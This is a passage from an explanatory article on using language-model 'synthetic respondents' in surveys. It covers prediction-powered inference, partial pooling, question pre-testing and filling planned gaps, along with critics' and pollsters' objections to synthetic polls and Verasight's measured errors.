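At 0.2, building thousands of models saves about 40 interviews, so a team would do better to interview 40 more people. At 0.8, the models save more than 1,000 interviews. But a personal model needs data about the person, and few teams have more than demographics for people they haven't interviewed, so the second column is the realistic case. Running each model many times doesn't help, because it doesn't add new people.

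The choice of w also matters. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary half as much as the answers, the best w is 0.4. Setting w to 1 adds more noise from the predictions than it removes, so an estimate from 1,000 respondents is only as precise as one from 952 respondents without predictions.

Hou and Wang describe a 2026 study in which Krsteski and colleagues applied the method to averages from two real surveys. A well-chosen w increased the effective sample size by about 14% for one measure of diet, but setting w to 1 made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. With the budgets the study tested, human answers were more useful for correcting the estimate than for fine-tuning the model. In 2025, David Broska and colleagues proposed a related method for social science, the "mixed subjects design", which combines human participants with model predictions.

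Older statistical methods are a strong baseline. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compared synthetic respondents with partial pooling, in which multilevel regression moves estimates for small groups towards the average. It used a Korean survey of media habits with more than 8,000 people a year. Partial pooling did better when the synthetic answers were used directly as the estimates, but not when they were used as one more predictor in a statistical model. This fits prediction-powered inference, where the human answers determine how much the predictions count.

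### Piloting questions and filling planned gaps

Survey teams can use synthetic respondents to try out questions without treating them as a substitute for the public. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this use by registering its predictions before the survey. The simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and on three of four traits they predicted which questions would separate groups. But they also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

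The simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than people do. If a team studying values dropped every question on which its simulated respondents agreed, it could lose questions that divide the public. It would be safer to use simulated respondents to find confusing wording, and then check with a few people whether it confuses them.

Personal models are also useful for filling planned gaps in a long questionnaire. To keep it short, a team can give each person a random third of the questions and have the models predict the rest from the answers they gave. Because the questions are assigned at random, the people who answer each one are a random subset of the sample, as prediction-powered inference requires. If 3,000 people take part and the correlation between predicted and actual answers is 0.5, the 1,000 answers to each question give about as precise an estimate as 1,200 answers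 would without predictions.

A team should spread the missing answers over all the questions. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, Bang and colleagues found that asking 50 people every question and pooling the results with the best model's was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and leaving the other half to the model was equivalent to surveying 72. If a team has to leave out some questions, it should keep at least one from each set of similar questions, since a real answer helps the model most with similar questions.

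### Measuring people or forecasting them

Critics also object to synthetic polls in principle. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer, argues that surveys should measure what people think, not predict it. It compares a synthetic poll to a thermometer that asks an AI model what your temperature probably is. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* rejects synthetic polls in its title. Pew has a rule against the practice, and Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion.

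Ordinary polls also involve prediction. Multilevel regression, for example, estimates opinions even for subgroups with no respondents. But those estimates draw on other people's answers to the same survey, so they change when public opinion does, whereas a language model's predictions come mostly from older text. Verasight found that THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, where a new survey would be most informative. For 14 Senate races in 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages.

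If people have a right to be asked, even accurate predictions of their answers aren't enough. Kirk and colleagues treat taking part in decisions about AI as a matter of justice, and correctly predicting Marta's answer doesn't let her take part. A company can reasonably ignore this when it wants to know which comments its customers will like, but a government that wants to cite public support for a rule can't. The government should publish how many people it asked, what they answered, and how much the models changed the estimate.
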